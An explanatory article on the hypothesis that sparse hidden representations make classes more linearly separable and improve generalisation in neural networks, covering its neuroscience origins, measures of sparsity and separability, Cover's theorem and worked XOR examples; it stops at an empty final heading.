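# Sparse hidden representations, class separability and generalisation in neural networks

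## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The lists that the inner layers produce are the network's hidden representations of its input. A hidden representation, or code, is sparse when only a few of its numbers differ from zero, and dense when most do. Many researchers have held that sparse codes make it easier to tell one class from another (a handwritten 3 from an 8, for example), and that a network that uses them makes fewer mistakes on data outside its training set.

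The idea began in neuroscience, and its justification changed as it moved into engineering. Readers need some basic concepts to follow that change.

### A small network

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function called the activation function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Neural Networks*). The output is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The ReLU comes up so often in work on sparsity because it can make a unit's activation exactly zero.

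A linear classifier also forms a weighted sum, then picks one class if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. With two inputs, the boundary between the classes is a straight line. With more inputs, it is a flat surface, or hyperplane. Two classes are linearly separable if some such boundary divides them without error.

Some very simple classes are not linearly separable. The XOR function takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute XOR. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin take from Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, both hidden units add the two inputs, and the second then subtracts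 1. The output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's.

| Input | Totals before the ReLU | Hidden representation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, the points lie on a straight line with the "1" cases in the middle, so a linear classifier cannot separate them from the cases at the ends. The ReLU changes only the −1 in the first row, which moves one end point off the line and makes the classes separable.

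This result is due entirely to the non-linearity. Each of the four inputs has as many non-zero numbers in its hidden representation as it had originally, so sparsity played no part, and the hidden layer has no more dimensions than the input. One toy network is not evidence about large ones, but it does show that the effects of a ReLU layer are not necessarily due to sparsity.

The weights here came from a textbook. A real network finds its own, by adjusting them step by step to reduce its errors on a set of labelled examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the network still gets wrong at the end, and test error is its share of wrong answers on examples held back from training. The two can differ a good deal. LeCun (2007), in *Learning a Deep Hierarchy of Sparse and Invariant Features*, gave the figures for one network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard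 collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Its training error was 0.01%, or about six images, and its test error was 0.70%, or 70 images. The difference between the two rates is the generalisation gap. (The XOR network has no such gap, since its four training examples are all the inputs there are.)

### Sparse coding and autoencoders

A network that learns to classify may or may not develop sparse codes. Two older techniques are designed to produce them, and neither needs labels.

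Sparse coding describes an input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed stock, the dictionary. Write the input as x, the dictionary as a matrix D whose columns are the vectors, and the list of weights as a. In the form that Lee (2013), in *Sparse Coding for Object Recognition*, gives as the most common, the code for x is the a that minimises

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty on the L1 norm of the code, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries (the L0 norm) would penalise density more directly, but finding the exact best code would then require a combinatorial search that is intractable in general. The dictionary is also learned from the data. The usual algorithms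 alternate between finding codes for the training inputs with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. They also keep every dictionary vector at unit length, because otherwise the vectors could grow while the code entries shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes a code from the input in a single pass, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. This makes it much faster to use than sparse coding, which has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. But if the code has more units than the input has dimensions, the network can simply copy the input and learn nothing about the data. LeCun presented sparsity as the solution. A sparse code can carry only limited information, so the network cannot reconstruct every possible input well, and training makes it best at reconstructing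 inputs like those in the training set. In his extreme example, the code is a single bit, so the decoder can reproduce only two inputs perfectly.

Both techniques are designed to reconstruct their input faithfully. Lee points out that sparse coding was never meant to tell classes apart, so any help its codes give a classifier is a by-product.

### From the brain to the classifier

Neuroscientists discussed sparse codes well before engineers did. *Horace Barlow a vision scientist for the ages* (2021), an obituary, credits the British physiologist Horace Barlow with a conjecture published in 1983 that the simple cells of the visual cortex give a sparse and efficient description of natural scenes. Simple cells are neurons that respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Rolls and Treves (1990) defined a sparse representation as one in which a stimulus activates only a small fraction of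 the neurons, and worked out when such codes help a network of neurons store information.

Another argument for sparse codes was that they save energy, because neurons use a lot of it to fire. Estimates from the early 2000s were that between 1 and 4% of the brain's neurons are active at any one time. A sparse code reduces firing but usually needs more neurons, each active less often. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, came to think that the original theory of efficient coding in the senses had put too much emphasis on compression and on using few neurons.

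In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the conjecture about simple cells into an algorithm in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They learned a dictionary of 192 vectors from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, using a cost with the same two parts as the formula above. They tried three penalties for sparseness, including the sum of absolute values, and got similar results with each. Nearly all the learned vectors were small, oriented, edge-like patterns that resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, which are the patterns of light to which those cells respond. Principal components analysis, a standard alternative, does not produce such patterns.

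This was a striking result about vision, but the experiment used no class labels and no classifier. Olshausen and Field did suggest that a sparse code would serve later stages of processing better, but their reason was that its outputs are more nearly independent of one another. Their code also did not expand the input, since it had 192 numbers for 256 pixels. They discussed codes with more elements than the input has dimensions at greater length in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

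The link to classification came from a group at New York University. In 2006 Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder and decoder with a sparsifying function between them and used the resulting features as the starting point for a digit classifier. They gave separate reasons for making the codes large and making them sparse. A large number of dimensions makes it more likely that image categories will be easy to separate, perhaps even linearly, while sparsity makes the code easier to interpret because it describes each image as a few parts. The slides of a summer-school talk from the same year, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, also connect the number of dimensions with separability and compare the approach with kernel methods, which classify data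 by mapping them implicitly into a space of many more dimensions.

The wording became looser within about a year. In *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (2007), Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun aimed to find representations that suit a supervised learner better than the raw input does. In his 2007 slides, LeCun wrote that sparse features "are easier to deal with for a classifier".

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), a paper written mainly to promote the ReLU, contains the sentence that best sums up the hypothesis. Glorot and colleagues listed linear separability among the advantages of sparsity and wrote that sparse representations are "more likely to be linearly separable" because they place the information in a high-dimensional space. Ranzato and colleagues had made the same argument in 2006, but they credited the high dimension rather than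 sparsity. Glorot and colleagues also warned that too much sparsity may hurt prediction, because it lowers the effective capacity of a network with the same number of units.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis as people usually state it contains three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

1. **Separability.** Sparser codes separate classes better.
2. **Generalisation.** Networks with sparser codes generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data.
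3. **Causation.** Sparsity itself brings these benefits, and they do not come from something that tends to accompany it, such as more dimensions, a non-linearity or better training.

The separability claim is about the geometry of a code. One can test it by training a linear classifier (a linear probe) on a hidden layer of a frozen network and comparing how well the probe separates the classes at different levels of sparsity. The margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example, is also useful to measure because when it is small, a slight change in the code can move an example across the boundary.

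Good separation of the training examples does not guarantee good generalisation. A code could have one unit for each training image, active only for that image. This is as sparse as a code can be while still responding to every training image. A linear classifier could then separate the training images perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, by giving each image's unit its own weight. But no unit would respond to a new image, so the classifier could only guess its label. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that a model with enough dimensions can always fit its training set but often performs poorly on the test set. Evidence for the generalisation claim therefore has to come from test error.

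For a sparse code to help with new data, a new picture of a familiar thing should activate roughly the same units as the old pictures did. Glorot and colleagues argued that small changes to the input leave the set of active units mostly intact if the code is robust as well as sparse. Sparse coding is often not robust. Lee reports that slightly shifting or rotating an image can lead the optimisation to choose a completely different set of dictionary vectors.

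Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because sparsity rarely changes alone. The digit experiments of Ranzato and colleagues are an example. An earlier, narrower network of nearly the same design had a test error of 0.95%. Widening its layers reduced the error to 0.70% without sparse features, and starting the first layer from sparse features reduced it to 0.60%. The extra width seems to have helped more than the sparse features. The last improvement, a difference of ten test images, also combines the effect of sparsity with the benefit of any sensible starting point. Comparing ReLU units with units that have a smooth activation function has a similar flaw, because it changes the activation function as well as the sparsity. Evidence for causation would have to come from an experiment that varies the sparsity while holding the number of units, the activation function, the data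 and the training procedure fixed, or from one that compares a sparse code with a dense code of the same size.

The answers affect two practical decisions. The first is whether to add a sparsity penalty when training a network. The penalty adds a coefficient to tune, and setting it too high reduces accuracy. If sparsity causes better generalisation, the penalty may be worth the extra work. If the improvement comes from extra units or the ReLU instead, a wider layer or a different activation function should bring the same gain without the penalty. Sparsity could still save computation, since a computer can skip the zeros, whether or not it improves accuracy.

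The other decision is which representation to give a classifier. Given a trained network with dense hidden layers, one can train a linear classifier directly on a layer, or first train a sparse autoencoder to translate that layer into a longer, sparser code and classify from the code. The second method takes more computation. The autoencoder computes its code from the dense layer, so the code cannot contain any information about the classes that the layer lacked, and it may well lose some. The second method can classify better only if the remaining information is easier for a linear classifier to use, or easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

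## How sparsity and class separability are measured

Researchers have used dozens of measures of sparsity and many of separability, and which of two layers is rated sparser or more separable sometimes depends on the measure. A few of these measures recur throughout the evidence on the hypothesis.

### Measures of sparsity

If an input's code has n entries, a₁ to aₙ, the fraction of units active for that input is the code's L0 norm, ‖a‖₀, divided by n. The coding level, f, is the average of this fraction over many inputs. If an average of 50 of a layer's 1,000 units are active per input, f is 0.05 and the activation sparsity is 95%.

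The L1 norm, ‖a‖₁ = Σ|aᵢ|, depends on the size of the entries as well as how many are nonzero. It is a convenient training penalty because it falls smoothly as entries shrink. L0 stays constant until an entry reaches exactly zero, so its gradient cannot guide an optimiser, as Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. But L1 is a poor way to compare the sparsity of two networks, because multiplying every activation in a layer by ten also multiplies L1 by ten, although the pattern of activity is the same.

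Dividing L1 by the L2 norm, ‖a‖₂ = √(Σaᵢ²), removes the effect of scale. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, used this ratio to define

Hoyer's measure = (√n − ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂) / (√n − 1)

It equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are the same size. The Treves-Rolls measure, which comes from neuroscience, is

Treves-Rolls = (Σaᵢ/n)² / (Σaᵢ²/n)

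On this measure, low values mean a sparse representation. It ranges from 1/n, when only one unit is active, to 1, when all units are equally active. If every active unit has the same activation, it equals the fraction of units that are active. The formula assumes that no activation is negative, which is true of firing rates and ReLU units. With other activation functions, one has to take absolute values first, or positive and negative activations will cancel.

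Four small codes show how the measures differ.

| Code | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Treves-Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 10.3 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The third code is as dense as the last by L0. The last code is sparser than the second by L1, even though the second has only one active unit. Hoyer's measure and the Treves-Rolls measure avoid both problems. They always rank non-negative codes of the same length n in the same order, because both then depend only on the ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂. Treves-Rolls equals (‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂)²/n.

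They differ when the layers have different widths. Suppose one copies every unit of a layer, so that the code 1, 0 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. Half the units are active before and after, and the Treves-Rolls measure stays at 0.5, but Hoyer's measure falls from 1 to 0.59. Hurley and Rickard think that a good measure should not change under such copying. This is one of six criteria against which they checked fifteen measures. Only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, met all six. Sort the entries from smallest to largest, a₍₁₎ to a₍ₙ₎, and the index is

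Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎/‖a‖₁) × (n − k + ½)/n

For a code of zeros and ones, this measure equals 1 minus the fraction of active units. Hoyer's measure is still used, however. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) adopts it because rescaling does not affect it, but acknowledges that the measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity.

Another of the six criteria is that adding the same constant to every entry should make a code less sparse. This matters for units that are active even at rest. Rolls and Tovee (1995) applied the Treves-Rolls formula to neurons' responses to 68 stimuli and got an average of 0.65, which they took to indicate a rather distributed code. After they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, the average was 0.33.

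### Few units per input, or few inputs per unit

Rolls and Tovee computed their figure for one neuron at a time, across all the stimuli. This measures lifetime sparsity, which means that each unit is active for few inputs. The same formula can be applied to one stimulus at a time, across all the neurons, to measure population sparsity, which means that few units are active for any one input. The activation sparsity of a layer is a form of population sparsity.

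In the following table, two layers of four units respond to the same four inputs.

| Input | Layer with all units in use | Layer with two dead units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Both layers have an L0 of 2 for every input and a coding level of 0.5, and they score equally on every other population measure. In the layer with all units in use, each unit is active for half the inputs, and the second unit alone separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. In the layer with dead units, two units are always active and two never are, so every input produces the same code and no classifier could use it to tell the inputs apart.

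Detecting the problem requires looking at the units individually, or at least counting those that never fire. Averaging over units does not reveal it, because the share of ones in the table is 0.5 for both layers, whether counted along the rows or down the columns.

Dead units can also make a layer look sparser than it is. Adding four silent units to the layer with all units in use would halve its coding level to 0.25 without changing what any linear classifier could do with it. Under Hurley and Rickard's criteria, adding zeros in this way must increase a sparsity measure. That is reasonable for describing a signal, but in a test of the hypothesis it means a layer can become "sparser" with no possible effect on accuracy.

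*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports similar sparsity in the rat auditory cortex, where only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any one tone. The neurons were not narrowly tuned, and a few responded across the whole range of frequencies. Responses were sparse partly because half of the cells did not respond to any of the sounds.

Papers also report sparsity on scales that run in opposite directions. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* uses the original Treves-Rolls formula for the lifetime sparsity of hidden units, so low values mean sparse. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses a rescaled version, (1 − Treves-Rolls)/(1 − 1/n), for both kinds of sparsity, where 0 means dense and 1 means a single unit is active. A reported sparseness of 0.2 could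 therefore mean either a sparse code or a dense one, depending on the formula.

### When activations are never exactly zero

Counting zeros works for ReLU layers, but most current language models use smoother activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, while ReLU turns both into zero. If only exact zeros count as inactive, nearly every unit in such a layer is active all the time, even if most activations are too small to matter.

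The obvious remedy is to count only the entries whose size exceeds some threshold ε, but the result then depends on ε. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) counted a group of eight neurons in their model of the visual cortex as active if it fired more than four spikes, and they note that a higher threshold gives a higher sparseness. A fixed threshold is also less strict in a layer whose activations are all ten times larger.

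Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compared three rules that adapt to the scale of each code. Each rule keeps the largest entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values of the code 10, −5, 3, 1, −0.6, 0.4 add up to 20.

- **Top-k** keeps a fixed number of entries. With k = 2 it keeps 10 and −5.
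- **Top-p** keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total. With p = 0.9 they must add up to 18, so it keeps 10, −5 and 3.
- **Max-p** keeps every entry at least p times as large as the largest. With p = 0.1 the cut-off is 1, so it keeps four entries.

Top-p and top-k gave very similar trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy, while max-p sometimes did worse. Szatkowski and colleagues chose top-p and set the cut-off according to the model's performance. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of activations that can be set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For the activations just before the last matrix multiplication in each feed-forward layer, critical sparsity was 50% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 74% in the 27-billion-parameter version. It rose less regularly with size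 in other model families and varied considerably between tasks.

Critical sparsity measures how much zeroing a model tolerates, which is different from how many of its units are inactive. A critical sparsity of 74% means that the model can do nearly as well without its smaller activations, but it is not evidence that the model does well because those activations are small.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with activation sparsity

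Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, often because they were pruned after training. It is the same for every input. A ReLU layer could lose 99% of its weights and still have every unit active, if each unit kept one positive weight on a positive input.

A set of codes has low rank when the codes span few dimensions, however many units there are. The codes (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3, 3) all lie on one line, so their rank is 1, but they contain no zeros. If four inputs each activate a different one of four units, the codes are as sparse as nonzero codes can be, and their rank is 4, the maximum. For real data, Szatkowski and colleagues use a smoothed version called effective rank. They take the singular values of a table of activations (how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions), divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ,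 and compute exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). Effective rank fell as models grew, while critical sparsity tended to rise. But two kinds of activation within the same models had similar effective ranks and quite different critical sparsities, so neither measure can replace the other.

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others, and measuring it requires labels. A unit that fires for only one image of a 3 and one image of an 8 among thousands of digit images has very high lifetime sparsity but does not respond more strongly to 3s than to 8s. With two equally common classes, a unit that fires for every member of one class and no member of the other is perfectly selective, though it is active for half the inputs.

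### Measures of separability

Two classes are linearly separable if some weights w and constant b make w·a + b positive for every code a in one class and negative for every code in the other. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) gives the equivalent definition that the convex hulls of the two classes do not overlap. The convex hull of a class is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

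Linear separability is a yes-or-no property, while the margin measures how far the classes are from the boundary. The margin is the smallest distance from the boundary, |w·a + b|/‖w‖, over all the examples. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that chooses the boundary with the largest margin. Like L1, the margin grows tenfold if every activation does, so comparing layers requires first dividing it by a measure of scale such as the average length of the codes.

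When no boundary separates the classes completely, the most direct measure is the accuracy of a linear probe. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, object that adding a classifier to a hidden layer and training it alters the representation. This happens only if the layers below keep learning, so a probe on a frozen network leaves the representation unchanged. In *Hidden Classification Layers* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2023), the classifiers attached to each hidden layer were meant to alter the representation, and training them together with the network raised the test accuracy of one small image-classification network from 66.2% to 71.5%. A probe's accuracy also depends on the training method and the amount of training data.

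Other measures need no trained classifier. The ratio of between-class to within-class scatter compares how far apart the classes are with how spread out each one is. Within-class scatter is the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its class. Between-class scatter is the sum of squared distances from each class mean to the overall mean, each multiplied by the number of points in the class. In Fisher's version, one looks for the single direction w along which the ratio is greatest:

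max over w of (wᵀS_b w)/(wᵀS_w w)

where the matrices S_b and S_w hold the two kinds of scatter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, caution that outliers can distort it, because it relies on class means.

Schilling and colleagues proposed the Generalised Discrimination Value (GDV). One first standardises each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by twice its standard deviation. Then, for D units,

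GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

The first term averages over classes and the second over pairs of classes. Randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of about 0, and more negative values mean better separation. For two round clouds of points with centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1), Schilling and colleagues got a GDV of −0.72 when the standard deviation along each axis was 0.2 and −0.14 when it was 1.

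Applying the GDV to sparse codes requires care. A dead unit has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero unless the unit is left out. After standardisation, a unit that fires for one input in a thousand has a value of about 16 for that input and close to zero for the rest. Rarely active units can therefore contribute very large distances.

Zhang and colleagues built their measure on the Minkowski difference, which is the set of all vectors one gets by subtracting a point of one class from a point of the other. The classes are linearly separable exactly when some flat surface through the origin has all these differences on one side. The measure, LS*, is the largest share of the differences that any such surface can have on one side. For the four XOR points it is 0.5. Computing it exactly is intractable for large datasets, so Zhang and colleagues also define substitutes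 such as

LS₁ = max over w of |Σ w·m| / Σ |w·m|

where m runs over all the differences. LS₁ is 1 for separable classes and close to 0 for classes that overlap heavily. They also state that LS* can never exceed the accuracy of the best linear classifier, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a single unit gives the values 1, 2 and 4 for one class and 3, 5 and 6 for the other. Eight of the nine differences have the same sign, so LS* is 0.89, while the best threshold classifies five of the six points correctly, or 0.83. LS* counts pairs of points, and a share of pairs is not an accuracy.

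### Two measures that disagree

Suppose that two layers, each with two units, encode the same eight inputs, four from class A and four from class B.

| | Diagonal layer | Clustered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for class A | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| Codes for class B | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 87.5% |
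| Between-class / within-class scatter | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| GDV | −0.03 | −0.52 |

The diagonal layer is better by linear accuracy. Its second number is larger than its first for every A and smaller for every B, so a boundary along the diagonal makes no errors. In the clustered layer, one A has the same code as the Bs, so no classifier can get all eight right. The GDV rates the clustered layer as better, and gives the diagonal layer a score barely distinguishable from that of shuffled labels. The diagonal layer's points are spread out along the diagonal, so an A is on average almost as far from the other As as from the Bs. A linear classifier can give that spread no weight, but the GDV averages over it. The scatter ratio in the table has the same weakness because it combines all directions. Fisher's version would pick out the direction across the diagonal, where the within-class scatter is zero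 and the ratio is infinite.

The GDV and the overall scatter ratio thus measure how tightly the classes cluster. Tight clustering often goes together with linear separability, and in Schilling and colleagues' networks, a more negative GDV in the last layer went with higher test accuracy. But the hypothesis is about how well flat boundaries separate the classes, so a sparser layer with a more negative GDV but the same probe accuracy would not support it.

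Linear measures can miss nonlinear class separation. Ben-Shaul and Dekel show that a linear probe fails on two intertwined spirals, or on one ring inside another, though a smooth curve separates the classes completely. *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that several linear measures scored XOR data worse than randomly labelled data, and rejects them for that reason. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure whether the classes are distinct at all, but a measure of whether a linear classifier can use a code should give XOR a poor score.

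### Training points and new points

All these measures depend on which data points are used. Schilling and colleagues trained networks of four depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that in every layer the classes were better separated for the training images than for the test images.

With linear separability the difference can be extreme, because almost any classes become separable in enough dimensions. For example, a layer of 1,000 units might encode 1,000 training images so that no image's code is a weighted sum of the others. Finding weights that give +1 for every image in one class and −1 for every image in the other then means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. A solution exists however the images are labelled, as with the code that had one unit per training image. When there are more images than units, a counting theorem gives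 the exact probability that randomly assigned labels are separable.

This is a serious problem for research on sparse codes because many of them expand the input into more dimensions. A wide, sparse layer may separate the training set perfectly when a narrow, dense one does not, only because it is wider. It is safer to fit the probe on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. It also helps to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. If the probe still reaches 100% on the training images, a perfect training score with the true labels is not evidence that the code has brought members of a class together.

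## Whether sparsity itself makes classes linearly separable

Glorot and colleagues gave their reason for expecting sparse codes to be linearly separable in half a sentence. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Sparse codes represent information in a high-dimensional space.
2. Classes are easier to separate with a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space.
3. So sparse codes are more likely to be linearly separable.

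A theorem supports the claim that classes are easier to separate in high-dimensional spaces. The claim that sparse codes occupy such spaces is weaker, because a code has as many dimensions as its layer has units, however few of them are active. The easier separation therefore comes from expanding the layer rather than from sparsity.

### Cover's theorem

Take p points in N dimensions and label each one A or B by tossing a coin. There are 2ᵖ possible labellings. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of them that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

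C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

The points have to be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution are almost always in general position.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Start with p points and a labelling that some boundary separates, then add a new point. If one of the separating boundaries passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two separable labellings of the larger set. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings count twice. This gives

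C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and repeated use of this rule, starting from a single point with its two labellings, leads to the formula. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, listed several people who had already proved the result, all with variants of a proof by the mathematician Schläfli.

Ten points have 1,024 labellings. The share that a boundary through the origin can separate rises quickly with the number of dimensions.

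| Dimensions | Separable labellings | Probability for random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 92 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 512 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 932 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

Letting the boundary miss the origin has the same effect as adding one dimension, so with a free bias the probability that random labels are separable reaches one half in four dimensions. In general, the probability is one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it changes more sharply around that ratio as both numbers grow. In 100 dimensions, random labels are separable about 99.9% of the time for 160 points and about 0.5% of the time for 240.

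More dimensions make separation easier but less informative about how to classify new points. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels would put it in different classes. His reasoning implies that, among the separable labellings of ten training points, a new point is ambiguous for 10% in two dimensions, 51% in five and 99.8% in ten. Cover noted that he had left out two things that help in practice: real classes form clusters, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them.

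Cover's formula depends on the number of points and the number of dimensions, not on sparsity. Cover also applied it to points after a non-linear mapping, such as one that appends the products of pairs of coordinates. If the mapped points are in general position, the formula still holds, and the number of dimensions is the number of coordinates the mapping produces. When all the original coordinates are non-zero, their products are too, so the theorem also applies to this completely dense code.

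### Width and sparsity

Sparsity and expansion into more dimensions are only loosely connected, as Glorot and colleagues' networks show. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the hidden layers had 1,000 units, so they reduced the number of dimensions by about two thirds, however sparse their activations were. For the MNIST digits, the same width was a modest expansion, from 784 to 1,000.

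Sparse codes are often wide because a layer with few active units needs more units in total to distinguish many inputs. If units are either on or off, a layer of ten units with five active can form 252 patterns. With only two active, it takes 23 units to form at least as many, and with one active it takes 252. The wider layer also brings the benefit of extra dimensions.

At a fixed width, sparsity can reduce the number of dimensions that the codes use. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends Cover's count to codes with exactly s non-zero entries. The count depends on how many points share each set of active units, and adding dimensions to the surrounding space does not change it. If all the points share the same s active units, the count is Cover's number for s dimensions. For example, ten inputs that all activate the same five units in a layer of 1,000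 have a one-in-two chance of being separable under random labels, the same as in a layer of five units.

Two classes of sparse codes can also fail to be linearly separable when each code has a different set of active units. Suppose that class A has the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and class B has (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½, ½, ½). A linear boundary that separated the classes would need this point to be on both sides, which is impossible. Adding 96 zeros to each code would reduce the share of active units from 50% to 2%, but the classes would still not be linearly separable.

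Sparsity does make separation easier in a theorem by Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, but there it is the labels that are sparse. They considered K random points in n dimensions, each of which belongs to the positive class with probability q. When K is much larger than n, the classes are almost certainly separable if

2Kq ln(K/n) < n

and almost certainly inseparable if the left side is clearly larger than the right. With ten times as many points as dimensions, the threshold for q is about 2.2%. Evenly split labels would become inseparable at around two points per dimension.

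When a unit should be active for only a few inputs, its target labels are sparse, so a linear threshold on the previous layer can produce its responses more easily. This helps a network form a sparse code, but it does not make the classes easier to separate once the code exists.

### XOR with four hidden units

XOR with inputs of +1 and −1 provides a small example in which a layer's sparsity can vary while its width stays fixed. Class A contains the inputs with equal signs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains those with opposite signs. The hidden layer has four ReLU units with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each unit subtracts a threshold t from its weighted sum before the ReLU, so raising t makes more units output zero.

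| | t = −2 | t = −1 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for (1, 1), class A | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Code for (−1, −1), class A | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Code for (1, −1), class B | 2, 4, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Code for (−1, 1), class B | 2, 0, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Active units per input | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Linearly separable | No | Yes | Yes |
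| Largest possible margin | None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Margin divided by length of code | None | 0.15 | 0.5 |

At t = −2, no unit's total falls below zero, so the ReLU changes nothing and the layer is linear. The two A codes and the two B codes have the same average, (2, 2, 2, 2), so no linear boundary can separate the classes. The four codes span only three dimensions, where by Cover's count 14 of the 16 possible labellings are linearly separable. The other two are XOR and XOR with the classes swapped.

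At t = −1, one total per input is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Three units are still active for every input, but the classes are now linearly separable, because adding the first and fourth numbers and subtracting the second and third gives 1 for every A and −1 for every B. The codes span four dimensions, so all 16 labellings are separable. As in the two-unit XOR network, the improvement came from the non-linearity.

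At t = 0, one unit is active per input, and the margin between the classes is twice as wide. Sparsity doesn't explain the wider margin, which grows steadily as t rises from −2 to 0 and is already 0.95 at t = −0.1, where three units are still active. Above zero, one unit remains active while the margin shrinks, reaching 0.25 at t = 1.5. The codes shrink in proportion, so the margin relative to their length stays at 0.5.

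Counting active units may be too crude a measure of sparsity. Hoyer's measure, which also reflects how unequal the entries are, rises from 0.37 at t = −2 to 0.49 at t = −1 and 1 at t = 0, and the relative margin rises with it. Changing t cannot show whether sparsity itself causes the larger margin, because it changes both the sparsity and the geometry of the code.

### Rotating the sparse code

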